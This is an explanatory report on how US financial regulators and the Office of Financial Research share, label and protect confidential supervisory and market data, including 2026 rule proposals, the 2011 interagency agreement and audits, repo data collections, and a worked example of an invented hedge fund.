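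The OCC (2026) has proposed deleting this warning. It argues that the threat of prosecution discourages lawful sharing and that recent court decisions cast doubt on when section 641 applies to such information. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, and the OCC would expect to refer cases to it only in "extraordinary circumstances". A leaker might therefore have little to fear from section 641 even under the current rules. The FDIC has not proposed a similar deletion, according to *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

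Employees also take what they know with them when they change jobs, so OFR staff who have seen confidential data face a one-year ban on working for or advising financial companies. Under the U.S. Code, the ban covers the director too and applies even to companies that have never reported to OFR. The Treasury Department's *Supplemental Standards for Ethical Conduct for Employees* (2011) put the ban into regulation.

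The year runs from an employee's last access to the data, so an analyst who lost access in January and resigned in October could join a hedge fund the following January. The Treasury can also shorten the ban for staff who had only limited access, provided this does not compromise confidential information.

Bank examiners face a narrower restriction. Under the eCFR's *One-year post-employment restrictions* (2011), a senior OCC examiner may not accept paid work from the bank they examined, or from a company that controls it, for a year after leaving the agency. A wider ban makes sense for OFR analysts, who may have seen data on many firms and could use it at almost any of them, but it may make it harder for OFR to hire people with market experience.

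The ban also does not cover many people who see the same data. It would not apply to an SEC economist who read OFR's file on Alder, although other ethics rules might. As OFR shares data more widely, more of the people who have seen it are outside the ban, which is OFR's strictest employment limit.

### The 2026 proposals on bank information

Much of what the Council might pool starts as confidential supervisory information, and banks hold copies of their own examination reports. In 2026 the FDIC and the OCC each proposed letting banks show this material to more outsiders without asking the agency first. The comment period for both proposals closed on October 5, 2026, the date set in the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2026). Neither agency had issued a final rule by early December.

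Banks currently need approval for most disclosures. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) reports that the agency routinely approves many requests, so requiring them wastes time. Under its proposal, a bank could share the material with its affiliates for business purposes. If the recipient signed a confidentiality agreement, the bank could also share it with:

- outside lawyers, accountants and auditors
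- a majority shareholder
- certain service providers, including financial technology companies
- people it had offered senior executive jobs
- up to three potential merger partners in five years.

The FDIC could sue to enforce these agreements without having signed them. The OCC's list is similar, but it also includes nonprofits, such as trade associations, that combine anonymised data from several banks. The OCC would require service providers to be incorporated in the United States, and banks would have to log the categories of information they shared with those providers.

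The OCC makes a reasonable case for loosening the rules. A company that wants to buy a bank needs to know what examiners have found wrong with it, and the OCC believes this need gives companies an incentive to get around the current restrictions. A lawful route with written conditions may be safer than informal hints. But an examination report could leak from any bidder, law firm or technology supplier that receives it, and the OCC warns that poorly controlled disclosure could lead to bank runs. The FDIC would include parent holding companies. The OCC left them out of its proposal because it does not supervise them and could not easily check that they followed the conditions, though it is still considering including them.

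The proposals would also change how information reaches other government bodies. The FDIC's current rule names particular federal agencies that may receive its information. Under the proposal, the FDIC could share with any federal or state agency for "good cause", which its officials would judge using eight factors:

- whether disclosure serves a legitimate regulatory, supervisory, resolution (handling a failed bank) or law enforcement purpose
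- whether the information is available elsewhere
- whether disclosure would burden or harm the FDIC
- the scope and nature of the information
- what the recipient intends to do with it
- whether disclosure is lawful
- whether it includes privileged or commercially sensitive material
- whether disclosure could endanger banks or financial stability.

These are sensible questions, but the FDIC doesn't rank them, and officials could consider other factors too. An official could probably justify either sharing or refusing to share. The practical change may be small, since the FDIC already uses this test internally.

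Under the OCC's proposal, a bank that wants to give the OCC's information to another federal agency would have to allow the OCC time to object. The OCC would have 15 days if the recipient was the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, and 30 days for any other agency. Those other agencies would also have to demand the information and sign a nondisclosure agreement that the OCC could enforce in court. If the SEC asked one of Alder's bank lenders for examination material, the 30 days could end just as Alder's notes fell due. The OCC could avoid the delay by approving the request early or sending the material itself.

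The OCC would also keep control of information after sharing it. Its conditions would "attach to and travel with" the information, and an agency that received information under such conditions would need the OCC's approval to pass it on. If a recipient misused the information, the OCC could order it to stop using the information and return or destroy it. Section 153(b) gives an originating agency no comparable control.

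The two approaches could conflict. The SEC could argue that the override in section 112 let it send the Council an OCC examination report without approval. The OCC could reply that the SEC had signed an agreement not to disclose the report, and that the override does not apply to such agreements.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors has asked the FDIC to prevent banks from disclosing state agencies' information by mistake. A bank supervised by both the FDIC and a state may hold confidential material from each, and could mistake some of the state's material for the FDIC's. The FDIC's proposal would not authorise the bank to release the state's material. But if the bank no longer had to ask the FDIC before sharing, the agencies might not notice the mistake until the material had been released.

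## The 2011 agreement on handling shared information

Section 112 requires the Council's members to keep shared information confidential but does not say how. All the members signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) that partly addresses this. It took effect on April 15, 2011, about nine months after the Dodd-Frank Act became law. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (CIGFO), which brings together the independent watchdogs of nine financial agencies, describes the MOU's main terms in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Controls over Non-public Information* (2012).

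### What the members agreed

The MOU defines non-public information broadly to include any data, information or reports that members submit, receive or share in connection with the work of the Council or OFR. The information can be in any form, including speech. If an OCC official on Council business told an SEC official over lunch that two banks wanted to cancel Alder's credit lines, the MOU would apply to the remark. The MOU covers a document only to the extent that it contains such information. If the SEC put one paragraph of OFR data into a 40-page memo of its own, the MOU would apply only to that paragraph.

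The MOU also presumes that anything members exchange under it is confidential, which protects a file the sender forgot to mark. But the presumption doesn't help recipients decide how careful to be. A draft agenda and a list of Alder's lenders are both confidential, though a leak of the list would do far more harm.

Each member promised to "take all steps reasonably necessary to preserve, protect and maintain" confidentiality and legal privilege. In effect, the MOU leaves each agency to apply its own controls. CIGFO points out that this assumes every member knows which steps are reasonably necessary, both in its own offices and when sending information elsewhere.

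This was probably the quickest way to reach an agreement. The members had different computer systems and staff rules, and they might have needed years to negotiate a common security standard. But an agency's information is only as safe as the recipient's controls, and the agency may not know what those are.

### Impact levels

The federal members did have one security framework in common, because the Federal Information Security Management Act applies to all of them. Under the act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets three impact levels, based on how much harm would follow if someone disclosed, altered or destroyed the information, or cut off access to it. Low impact means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm, such as deaths, a major financial loss, or an agency losing the ability to perform one of its main functions.

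The agency that owns or looks after the information chooses the level, and each level has a minimum set of security controls. A computer system that holds information at several levels must meet the requirements for the highest. An agency would therefore have to upgrade a moderate-impact system to store even one high-impact file on it.

In 2012 all the federal members handled information at the moderate level. Agencies can decide how to implement the controls for that level and can go beyond the minimum, so two agencies may protect the same file quite differently.

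The levels also don't fit financial data well, because NIST's definitions focus on harm to an agency's own operations, assets and people. A leak of the Alder file might start a run on the company and cost its lenders billions while barely affecting the SEC's work. An official could still rate the file as high impact by arguing that a financial regulator has failed in its mission if its leak starts a run. The Treasury used a more suitable test in its reply to CIGFO's audit, where it described high-impact data as data whose release could have a catastrophic effect on the financial system.

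Under the federal security act, the agency that owns information must ensure that proper controls protect it even after it goes to another agency, but the MOU has the recipient apply its own controls. The OCC could therefore be responsible for the safety of a file on SEC computers, under controls that it did not choose.

### How the inspectors general carried out the audit

Jon Rymer, the FDIC's inspector general, proposed the audit in December 2011. It became the first project of a CIGFO working group, and CIGFO's annual report for 2012 lists seven inspector general offices that took part. From February to May 2012, each office surveyed the agency or agencies it oversees, using a questionnaire based on NIST's recommended security controls. Agencies replied in writing or in interviews, and the offices asked for clarification when needed.

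The survey covered 11 agencies and offices: the Treasury, the eight other federal agencies with voting seats, OFR and the Federal Insurance Office. It left out the insurance member and the three state regulators, although CIGFO understood that they had also received non-public information. State members serve for two years and the insurance member for six, and CIGFO was unsure whether safeguards would stay in place when a member was replaced. The Treasury replied that the insurance member and his two advisers used the Treasury's secure systems, but it gave no such assurance about the state members.

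The inspectors collected policies but did not check whether the controls worked, whether they matched the risks, or whether staff followed them. An agency could truthfully have told CIGFO that it required encryption even if some of its staff ignored the requirement, as some SEC staff had. CIGFO's *Annual Report of the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight* (2013) describes an August 2012 report by the SEC's inspector general on a lab whose staff inspected the computer networks of stock exchanges and clearing agencies. They had used laptops with no encryption or virus protection, against SEC policy, and had left them unattended in hotel rooms and connected them to public wireless networks. Later tests found no sign of a breach on the laptops they covered.

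### Differences in marking and handling

CIGFO found that the federal members used seven labels for non-public information: Confidential, Sensitive But Unclassified, Controlled Unclassified, Sensitive, Business Sensitive, Restricted, and Predecisional. Each label stood for particular controls at the agency that used it, but staff at another agency could not easily know what those controls were, or whether "Sensitive" meant the same as "Predecisional".

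Agencies also had different rules for handling information, with some having thorough policies and others having few. CIGFO listed six common differences, including in the rules for contractors and meetings.

| Subject | Stricter agencies | Other agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Explicit rules, such as a ban on discussing the information by mobile phone | No explicit rules |
| Encryption | Specific rules on when to encrypt | No specific rules |
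| Buying and selling securities | Extra limits on employees with important non-public information, and on their families | Only the ethics standards for all federal employees |
| Tracking | One agency was setting up a system to record what it exchanged with the Council and OFR | Most had no such system |

The rules on conversations mattered because Council members often talked by phone. According to CIGFO, the Council held six teleconferences between July and December 2011. Four were about stress in financial markets, including one about the brokerage MF Global, held the day it filed for bankruptcy.

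Some of this variation was harmless, since an agency that received only draft rules and meeting papers had less need for strict controls than one that held data on individual firms. By early 2012 the members had mostly exchanged this routine kind of information. CIGFO concluded that the differences made it less certain that recipients would protect information as well as senders did. It reported no leaks caused by the differences, and it left the Council to assess how serious the risk was.

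### One memo at two agencies

CIGFO did not name the agencies with the strictest and loosest rules, so this example uses an invented bank regulator with strict rules and an invented market regulator with few. The bank regulator writes a memo naming three banks that want to cancel Alder's credit lines, and marks it "Restricted". Under the bank regulator's rules for this label, staff must encrypt the memo, record every copy and never discuss it by mobile phone. Anyone who has read it must not trade shares in the three banks.

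An official encrypts the memo and sends it to the market regulator, which has no "Restricted" label. The analyst who receives it guesses that "Restricted" means the same as "Sensitive", which her agency puts on anything it does not want to publish. She saves an unencrypted copy on a shared drive that outside contractors maintain, and discusses the memo with a colleague by mobile phone. She then copies the banks' names into a briefing and marks it "Predecisional", because the Council has not yet decided what to do about Alder.

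A week later, a newspaper names one of the banks. The bank regulator asks who saw the memo, but the market regulator cannot answer because it kept no record.

It would be hard to show that the market regulator broke the MOU, because it treated the memo as confidential and could argue that it took the steps it thought reasonably necessary. Both agencies rated the memo as moderate impact, so neither could tell from the rating that their controls differed. The bank regulator could have avoided much of the trouble by writing on the memo that it must be encrypted, that each copy must be recorded, and that it must not be discussed by mobile phone. The analyst could have followed those instructions without knowing what "Restricted" meant.

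Leaks from joint work can be hard to trace. In October 2011 a banking news organisation published a confidential draft of the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account. The SEC had developed the draft with four other agencies. CIGFO reports that the SEC's inspector general could not identify anyone at the SEC who had leaked it. None of the SEC files he reviewed contained a draft that exactly matched the published one.

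### Attempts to agree on common labels

Confusion over labels extended well beyond financial regulators. In November 2010 President Obama signed Executive Order 13556, which described the government's markings as an "inefficient, confusing patchwork". The order put the National Archives in charge of a common system for sensitive unclassified information, but the system was unfinished when CIGFO did its audit, so CIGFO advised the Council to find its own solution in the meantime.

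The Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the National Credit Union Administration already had a partial solution through their membership in the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which coordinates bank supervisors. The council's task force on information sharing gave them a place to discuss the security and consistency of the data they exchanged. CIGFO did not list the SEC or the CFTC as members, so the problem could still arise when a bank regulator sent a memo to a market regulator.

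By March 2012 the Council's Data Committee was coordinating a project on classifying, marking and handling data. OFR planned to develop its own classification in fiscal 2012, then work with the members in fiscal 2013 on either a common classification or a mapping between their existing ones. Under a mapping, the analyst might have had to treat "Restricted" memos from the bank regulator as "Confidential". A mapping is easier to adopt because agencies can keep their own labels, but it works only if the recipient has a label with equally strict controls. An agency with no rule on encryption may not have such a label.

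### No plan for a crisis

CIGFO also asked agencies whether the new information they would handle under the Dodd-Frank Act might need a higher impact level. Nearly all thought moderate was still appropriate. One agency replied that some of its information could become high impact under certain economic conditions. The Council's secretariat, OFR and the Federal Insurance Office could not rule this out for information they might develop later. Regulators would soon receive more sensitive material, because some of the largest institutions had to submit their first living wills (plans for winding them down if they failed) by July 1, 2012.

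A file's impact level can therefore rise even if the file doesn't change. In calm markets, a leaked list of Alder's lenders might embarrass the company and lose it some business. If investors had just abandoned two similar lenders, the same list could start a run.

Agencies would need time and money to prepare for high-impact data. If their staff could download or print files from a secure Treasury system, only each agency's own controls would protect those copies. CIGFO warned that a sudden economic shock might force members to exchange high-impact data before proper controls were in place. It suggested a contingency plan for exchanging data quickly and safely in a crisis that also covers the insurance and state members.

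Christopher Meade, the Treasury's acting general counsel, replied on June 12, 2012 on behalf of the Council's chair. He wrote that if such issues arose, members and their agencies "would review how to address them". CIGFO repeated in response that it would be valuable to prepare. It had made no formal recommendations because the Council was still developing.

The Treasury had some reason to wait, because the members had shared little sensitive data, none of the agencies was handling high-impact information, and better controls would cost money. But a basic plan didn't have to require every agency to upgrade its systems. The members could have agreed, for example, to read high-impact files on paper at the Treasury and leave without copies. If they waited until Alder was in trouble, they might share its file without proper protection, or withhold it from an agency that needed it.

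### Later audits at the SEC and the FHFA

The SEC's inspector general followed up in March 2013 with an audit of how the SEC protected the information it exchanged with the Council, OFR and other member agencies. CIGFO summarises its findings and five recommendations, two of which dealt with tracking and marking.

| Weakness | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Staff and contractors using web-based email could save sensitive files on computers outside the SEC | Prevent remote users from saving these files on public computers |
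| The SEC had appointed nobody to take charge of the information it exchanged | Assign contacts to act as owners of the information |
| The SEC had no complete procedure for listing documents and checking their labels | Set up a system to identify and track documents, and write procedures for marking them |
| New contractors had 30 days after getting a network account to complete security training | Make contractors read and sign the SEC's technology rules before they get access |

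The tracking system would have let the SEC answer the question that the market regulator could not. Two of the other recommendations covered only part of the problems they addressed. A control on public computers might not stop an employee from saving a file on a home computer, and contractors who signed the rules could still use the network before completing their training. CIGFO's summary does not record whether SEC managers accepted the recommendations.

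The accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen carried out a similar audit for the inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), who issued it on September 28, 2012. The public version of *CliftonLarsonAllen LLP's Audit of FHFA's Controls and Protocols* (2012) contains only the audit's objective and an explanation that the inspector general withheld the rest because people could use it to get around the agency's controls.

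A list of weaknesses could help an intruder, which is a good reason to withhold details. But withholding them leaves the public unable to tell whether the auditors found serious problems or hardly any. The published summary of the SEC's weaknesses suggests that the FHFA's inspector general might have been able to release a similar one, although the FHFA's weaknesses may have been easier to exploit.

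### Changes since 2011

It is unclear whether the members have revised the MOU or which differences in marking and handling they have resolved. The Data Committee's project was due to produce a common classification or a mapping by the end of September 2013. Two months earlier, CIGFO listed the protection of non-public information among the topics its members had discussed over the past year. The inspectors general also believed that the Council should do more to establish regular procedures.

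FSOC's *Rules of Organization of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2010), as amended in April 2018, make the chair responsible for coordinating how agencies collect and distribute information. The section on sharing sets no common labels and does not mention encryption or tracking. Members may join meetings by phone if the chair consents and they arrange "appropriate security measures", which the provision does not define.

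The rules also let people other than the 15 members take part. The heads of the federal agencies can delegate much of their authority to other officials, and state regulators can name alternates to attend when their member cannot. Each change of representative may give another person access to sensitive material, and a state alternate may work under rules that CIGFO's audit did not cover.

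## How shared data are collected, stored and combined

The 2011 agreement lets each agency choose how to protect shared information. OFR protects it in the OFR Analytical Environment, the servers, cloud services and databases its researchers use. The Department of the Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment* (2026), dated June 3, explains how data move through this environment. Agencies write these assessments for systems that hold personal information, so the document covers names and addresses more fully than trades.

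### Inside OFR's analytical environment

OFR takes in data from government agencies, an industry body and many commercial vendors.

| Source | Examples of data |
|---|---|
| CFTC | Quarterly reports from commodity pools, which are funds that trade futures |
| SEC | Financial reports from brokers |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Mortgage records |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | Flood insurance policies |
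| FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body | Form PF records |
| S&P Global, PitchBook, Preqin, CoreLogic and other vendors | Credit ratings, private fund data, property ownership |

When the CFTC sends OFR its quarterly file on commodity pools, for example, the file first enters an isolated zone between the outside world and OFR's internal network. There OFR scans it for malware and checks that it wasn't damaged or altered in transit. If the file passes, OFR moves it to internal storage. OFR also checks that the data are complete and in the right format, but it relies on the filing firms to ensure that they are accurate.

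A small group of staff then converts the file into a form that researchers can use. These staff keep the long-term copy and supply data sets to researchers, who work in a separate area with more computing power. A researcher's copy should last only as long as the project, and anything worth keeping goes back to long-term storage when the project ends. This limits the number of old copies, but only if someone keeps track of when projects end.

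Access depends on a person's role, and OFR blocks former employees from the data. An audit log records which files each user opened, what they searched for and when. The Department of the Treasury writes that staff can easily track and rectify wrongful disclosures. The log should help to identify who opened a leaked file, but staff cannot undo the disclosure once a hedge fund's competitor has read the file.

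OFR rates the data sets that contain personal information as moderate impact and labels them "OFR Restricted Controlled". That label is not among the seven that the inspectors general found in 2012, which suggests that agencies still don't use the same set of labels. The system passed its latest security review in March 2026.

The assessment is least helpful on sharing. Officials ticked neither the box for systems that share personal information outside the Treasury nor the box for systems that do not. They also indicated that OFR does not have to keep a list of outside disclosures. The Privacy Act requires such a list only for systems in which users look people up by name or number, and OFR's is not one of them. OFR may well track its transfers of financial data in some other way. But if data leaked, a log of OFR's own users would not show which SEC analysts had opened the SEC's copy.

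### The joint platform and its closure

For about two years, OFR also ran the Joint Analysis Data Environment (JADE), a platform on which staff from different agencies could analyse the same data. JADE grew out of a pilot that OFR ran with the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to OFR's *Climate Data and Analytics Hub* fact sheet. *OFR Advances Data-and-Analytics Platform Following Successful Pilot* (2023) announced a larger version in April 2023, and JADE opened on July 28.

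Researchers, analysts and support staff at any member agency could request access. The Office of Financial Research (OFR) planned to add about three agencies a quarter, according to its *Joint Analysis Data Environment* page. Several agencies had users on the platform by the end of September 2023. Over the next year, OFR added more users, along with data for research projects the Council had approved.

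The Council chose climate-related financial risk as the first subject. At launch, the Office of Financial Research (2023) offered public data on fires and floods alongside financial data, and it later added commercial data. For example, a researcher could have compared flood records with property values without buying the data or a powerful computer.

The Office of Financial Research (OFR) reports in its fiscal 2027 budget document that it shut JADE down and kept the analytical environment as its internal platform. This was a sharp change from its *Strategic Plan FY25-26*, which called for using JADE to help meet many of the office's goals through 2026. The budget document gives no specific reason for the closure, but it describes narrower priorities, an 11 percent budget cut and a 47 percent fall in the workforce during fiscal 2025. OFR expected to have the equivalent of 72 full-time staff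 in 2026, down from 189 the year before.

OFR's descriptions of JADE mention only public and commercial data. Agencies therefore probably never used the platform to analyse one another's confidential records together, which would have been the hardest kind of sharing to support.

A platform like JADE can be safer than sending files to each agency because OFR can keep one copy, decide who may open it and record what they do. An intruder might find everything at once, but OFR would have only one system to defend. Now that JADE has closed, an agency that wants to analyze OFR's data itself is more likely to need its own copy.

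### Finding and matching records

Agencies need to know what data the others hold before they can combine it. From 2014 to 2025, the Council's Data Committee published a yearly catalogue of the data that member agencies collected. The 2023 edition listed 540 collections, according to RegReport's *Data collections surpass 500 in latest compilation from federal financial research agency* (2023). Each entry described a collection and named the agency that ran it and the form it used, but contained none of the data. An SEC analyst could learn from the catalogue, without seeing anything confidential, that the Federal Reserve collected a certain report, and then ask for that report.

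The catalogue had gaps because each agency decided which of its collections to list. According to the Office of Financial Research's *Interagency Data Inventory* page, OFR ended the catalogue so agencies could focus on newer inventories covering the whole federal government. The 2025 edition is still online, but it will become less useful as agencies start new collections.

Analysts can match records across data sets using the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code. Firms around the world had obtained about 3.08 million identifiers by the end of fiscal 2025. The records behind the codes can also name a firm's parent company, which helps analysts connect the borrowing of a fund manager that may use a dozen legal entities, each with its own code.

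In June 2026 nine agencies adopted the identifier as a common standard. The Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 had required them to agree on standards that would make their data easier to combine. Their joint rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), also sets standards for dates, currencies, countries and types of financial product. It calls for data formats that computers can search and read, as far as practicable.

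The rule took effect on October 1, 2026, but it did not change what any firm has to report. Seven of the nine agencies must write their own rules, to take effect within two years of the joint rule. Even then, an agency can comply and still use its own codes in some reports if it finds the common identifier infeasible or too disruptive.

Firms had objected to the cost. A US firm pays roughly $50 to $100 to register for an identifier and the same each year to renew it, and may have to update its computer systems. Some commenters argued that an identifier with a fee doesn't meet the act's requirement that it be "available under an open license". The agencies replied that anyone can look up and reuse the identifiers for free, and that the joint rule imposes no costs because it doesn't require anyone to use them. The second reply is correct, but it also means that the joint rule does little until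 agencies act on it.

Agencies may be slow to write financial data standards into their rules. The Office of Financial Research (OFR) counts how often they do so, and the number fell from seven in fiscal 2024 to zero in fiscal 2025. OFR attributes the fall to the administration's policy of deregulation.

The rule also lacks a common code for individual securities and a common dictionary of financial terms. The agencies had proposed the code but dropped it after many commenters objected. Without a common dictionary, two reports may identify the same fund and give its "borrowing", but only one may subtract the money the fund has lent to others. An analyst who compared the figures without knowing this could see a problem that did not exist or miss a real one.

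### What the repo data showed

Repos are the best-documented case of OFR filling a data gap and then combining the results. Three data collections now cover the repo market. The amounts below are daily averages for July to September 2025, from OFR's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025).

| Part of the market | Who collects the data | Average outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Tri-party, where the Bank of New York Mellon handles the collateral and settlement | Federal Reserve Bank of New York | $3.1 trillion |
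| Centrally cleared | OFR | $4.4 trillion |
| Non-centrally cleared bilateral | OFR | $5.0 trillion |

OFR gets the cleared data from clearing houses with little reporting burden. PolicyRisk (2025), summarising a Treasury notice, puts that burden at about 3,000 hours a year for the two organisations that report.

OFR had to collect the bilateral repo data directly from firms. Its 2024 rule, *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions*, requires daily reports from certain brokers, dealers and other financial companies with large exposures. OFR called the lack of data a "critical blind spot" in the rule, according to a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *U.S. Adopts Reporting Rules for Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Transactions*.

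Brokers and dealers began reporting repo data in December 2024. The other companies were due to start in April 2025, but the Office of Financial Research (OFR) gave them until June 30. Regulators therefore had no full view of the repo market until almost 15 years after the Dodd-Frank Act gave OFR the power to collect the data.

The full repo market was about $700 billion larger than earlier estimates. Most of the repos that the last group of companies reported were in foreign currencies, especially the euro. Many of the firms involved also borrow or lend in dollars, so the Office of Financial Research can now look for ways that trouble abroad might reach US markets.

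The data also identify the firms on each side of most trades. *Who Participates in Repo?* (Cenicola, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) combined all three collections for the second half of 2025 and sorted the firms into 11 types. Money market funds lent $2.9 trillion and borrowed nothing. Hedge funds were the largest net borrowers, borrowing $2.8 trillion and lending $1.0 trillion.

Money market funds and hedge funds mostly do not deal with each other directly. In the tri-party data, money market funds lend to dealers and banks, and hedge funds hardly appear. In the bilateral data, dealers and banks lend to hedge funds. An analyst with only the tri-party data could conclude that money market funds had lent to large, closely supervised dealers. With both datasets, the analyst can see that dealers borrow from cautious savers and lend to heavily indebted funds. If money market funds suddenly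 withdrew, dealers might have to cut their lending to hedge funds, which might then have to sell bonds.

Cenicola and colleagues also found that bilateral repos often have a haircut of zero. A haircut is the gap between the value of the collateral and the size of the loan. With a 2 percent haircut, a fund must put up $2 of its own money for every $100 of bonds it buys, so $1 billion can support at most $50 billion of bonds. With no haircut, the loan terms don't limit how much the fund can buy. A fund that looks safe can quickly get into difficulty if its lenders start to require a haircut.

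The data have helped other agencies too. The SEC is requiring firms to centrally clear many Treasury repos. OFR found that the share of Treasury repos already cleared this way peaked at 72 percent at the end of 2025, then settled at about 62 percent. The Office of Financial Research's *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026* (2026) concludes that clearing at least 72 percent is operationally possible. The SEC could not have calculated the share from cleared trades alone, because it also needed to know how many trades were not cleared.

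OFR's data still have gaps. In part of the cleared market, brokers arrange trades without telling either side who the other is, and the data don't link the two sides. The collections show what a fund has borrowed through repos, but OFR needs Form PF to see whether the fund has the cash to cope if lenders change their terms.

### One fund's records, joined

Rowan Fund is an invented hedge fund. Its latest Form PF record shows $20 billion of Treasury bonds, $4.5 billion of loans to private companies, and $0.5 billion of cash, for total assets of $25 billion. It has borrowed $23 billion, so its investors' own money is $2 billion. For simplicity, suppose the record gives only the total value of the Treasury bonds. The fund has a lot of debt, but most of its assets look safe and easy to sell.

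Four dealers have lent Rowan $6 billion, $5 billion, $5 billion and $4 billion through overnight repos with no haircut. The same Treasury bond, which matures in 2036, secures each loan. Each dealer knows about its own loan and may assume that Rowan's other bonds are more varied.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The largest dealer's loan | $6 billion, due tomorrow, against the 2036 bond | The other $14 billion, and the fund's cash |
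| All four dealers' loans | $20 billion, due tomorrow, against the 2036 bond | The fund's cash and other assets |
| Form PF | $20 billion of Treasury bonds, $0.5 billion of cash, $2 billion of investors' money | Which bonds, and when the loans fall due |
| All of these joined | 80 percent of the fund's assets are in one bond, paid for with overnight loans 40 times the size of its cash | Any change since the fund filed Form PF |

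An analyst needs both the repo records and Form PF to see that Rowan has made one very large bet and could lose its funding overnight. A fund with $200 billion of varied assets and $10 billion of cash could have taken out the same four repo loans and been in no danger. Rowan's entries on Form PF could also have come from a fund with dozens of different Treasury bonds and loans that last for months.

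If all four dealers become nervous and ask for a 5 percent haircut, they will lend only $19 billion against the $20 billion of bonds, so Rowan must repay $1 billion. It has $0.5 billion of cash and can't sell its private loans quickly, so it has to sell some of the 2036 bonds. Each $1 billion of bonds sold raises $1 billion, but $950 million of that must repay the borrowing those bonds secured, which leaves only $50 million to close the gap. To raise the missing $0.5 billion, Rowan must therefore sell $10 billion of bonds, half of its bond holdings.

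A sale that large would probably push the price down. Each 1 percent fall in the price of $20 billion of bonds costs Rowan $200 million, a tenth of its investors' money. If public information shows that only $50 billion of the 2036 bond exists, Rowan holds 40 percent of it, and other holders would lose money from the fall too.

This analysis depends on matching records correctly. The Department of the Treasury explains that when OFR joins Form PF to Form ADV, the form on which investment advisers register, it matches them by registration numbers, employer numbers and fund names. If the largest dealer had recorded its loan under a subsidiary called "RF Trading", analysts might miss it and find $14 billion of loans instead of $20 billion. If they wrongly added another fund's loans, they could raise a false alarm. Timing can also mislead them, because OFR receives the bilateral repo data every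 day, but a Form PF record may be months old, and Rowan may have raised more cash since then.

### Why the joined record is more sensitive

The details that make Rowan's joined record useful to a regulator would also help someone who wanted to profit from the fund's collapse. If the records were separate, a trader would have to steal the Form PF record to learn that Rowan had little cash, and a dealer's record to learn which bond it would have to sell. A trader who stole the joined record would have both facts and would know that any haircut above 2.5 percent would use up Rowan's cash and force a sale. The trader could bet against the 2036 bond, then spread rumours about Rowan among its dealers.

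Even without a hostile trader, a dealer that learned about the other three loans would have good reason to ask for its money back before the other lenders did. The leak could then cause the forced sale that regulators had combined the records to prevent.

OFR would therefore need to protect the joined record at least as well as its most sensitive part, here the Form PF data, which are covered by a strict confidentiality clause. Even that may not be enough, because joining two moderate-impact files can produce a table that would do far more harm if released than either file would. The Treasury's assessment describes how OFR classifies its data sets, but not whether OFR raises the rating after a researcher joins them.

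The risk grows with the number of funds. Cenicola and colleagues counted 189 hedge fund groups that borrowed through repos. If OFR joined the records for all of them, the resulting table would show which funds were closest to failure and what would make each one fail. In 2012, the Treasury described high-impact data as data whose release could have a catastrophic effect on the financial system, and this table would arguably fit that description. However, a researcher could build it in a temporary workspace from files rated as moderate.

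OFR can lower the risk by sharing less detailed results. The study of repo participants reports totals for each type of firm and names none of the borrowers. It also merges six parts of the cleared market into one chart because of "reporting constraints". Grouping protects large categories better than small ones. A total for 189 hedge fund groups reveals little about any of them, but the borrowers included only ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. One of those ten could subtract its own borrowing from the total to learn the combined borrowing of its nine competitors.

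Totals are also less useful for preventing a failure. If OFR told the SEC only that hedge funds as a group had borrowed $2.8 trillion, the SEC would not know to call Rowan. As with the Alder file, OFR could give each regulator only the part of the record it needs. The SEC could act on the fund's name, the bond and the total size of the loans, while the dealers' supervisors could ask about haircuts on large loans against the 2036 bond without learning Rowan's name.

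## Why agencies have shared less than the law allows

Regulators can spot a fund like Rowan only if each agency shares its part of the record. The Dodd-Frank Act mostly permits this sharing but does not require it, and agencies have often been slow to do it. Nobody appears to have published a count of refused requests, so the evidence comes from disputes, audits and budgets. Besides the fear of security breaches, the reasons appear to include a legal condition that many recipients could not accept, rivalry between agencies, weak routines, data that did not match, and unstable support for OFR.

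### The promise to pay legal costs

The credit default swaps that AIG sold are one type of swap, a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a default. No regulator had a full record of swaps before the crisis, so the Dodd-Frank Act required firms to report them to central databases called swap data repositories, which the CFTC and the SEC oversee.

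Under sections 728 and 763 of the act, the Council, the bank regulators and foreign authorities could get data from a repository only if they agreed in writing to keep it confidential. They also had to promise an indemnity, meaning that they would cover any expenses that the repository and its regulator incurred in litigation over the data.

If the OCC had obtained Rowan's swap records from a repository, and Rowan had later sued the repository over a leak, the OCC would have had to pay the repository's legal bills. The act did not limit the promise to leaks the recipient caused, so the OCC might have owed money even if the repository's own staff were to blame.

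Many public bodies could not promise this indemnity. It had no upper limit, and US agencies generally may not commit money that Congress has not provided. Foreign authorities often faced similar restrictions. In March 2012 Ethiopis Tafara, then the SEC's head of international affairs, told Congress that it should consider removing the requirement. The CFTC could still share swap data that it held itself, but other regulators could not get data directly from the repositories.

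Congress repealed the indemnity requirement in a December 2015 highway funding law, more than five years after enacting it, but kept the confidentiality agreement. The indemnity might have made some recipients more careful, because a leak could have cost them money. But it did not require them to encrypt the data or limit who could see them, and it mainly determined who would pay after a leak. The confidentiality agreement does more to protect the data, and agencies can sign it.

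### Independence and rivalry

The regulators kept their separate powers and duties when they joined the Council. The Treasury Secretary acknowledged that neither he nor the Council could force agencies to coordinate or adopt compatible policies, according to *Financial Stability* (2012), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Several agencies told GAO that they needed to balance coordination against their own legal duties.

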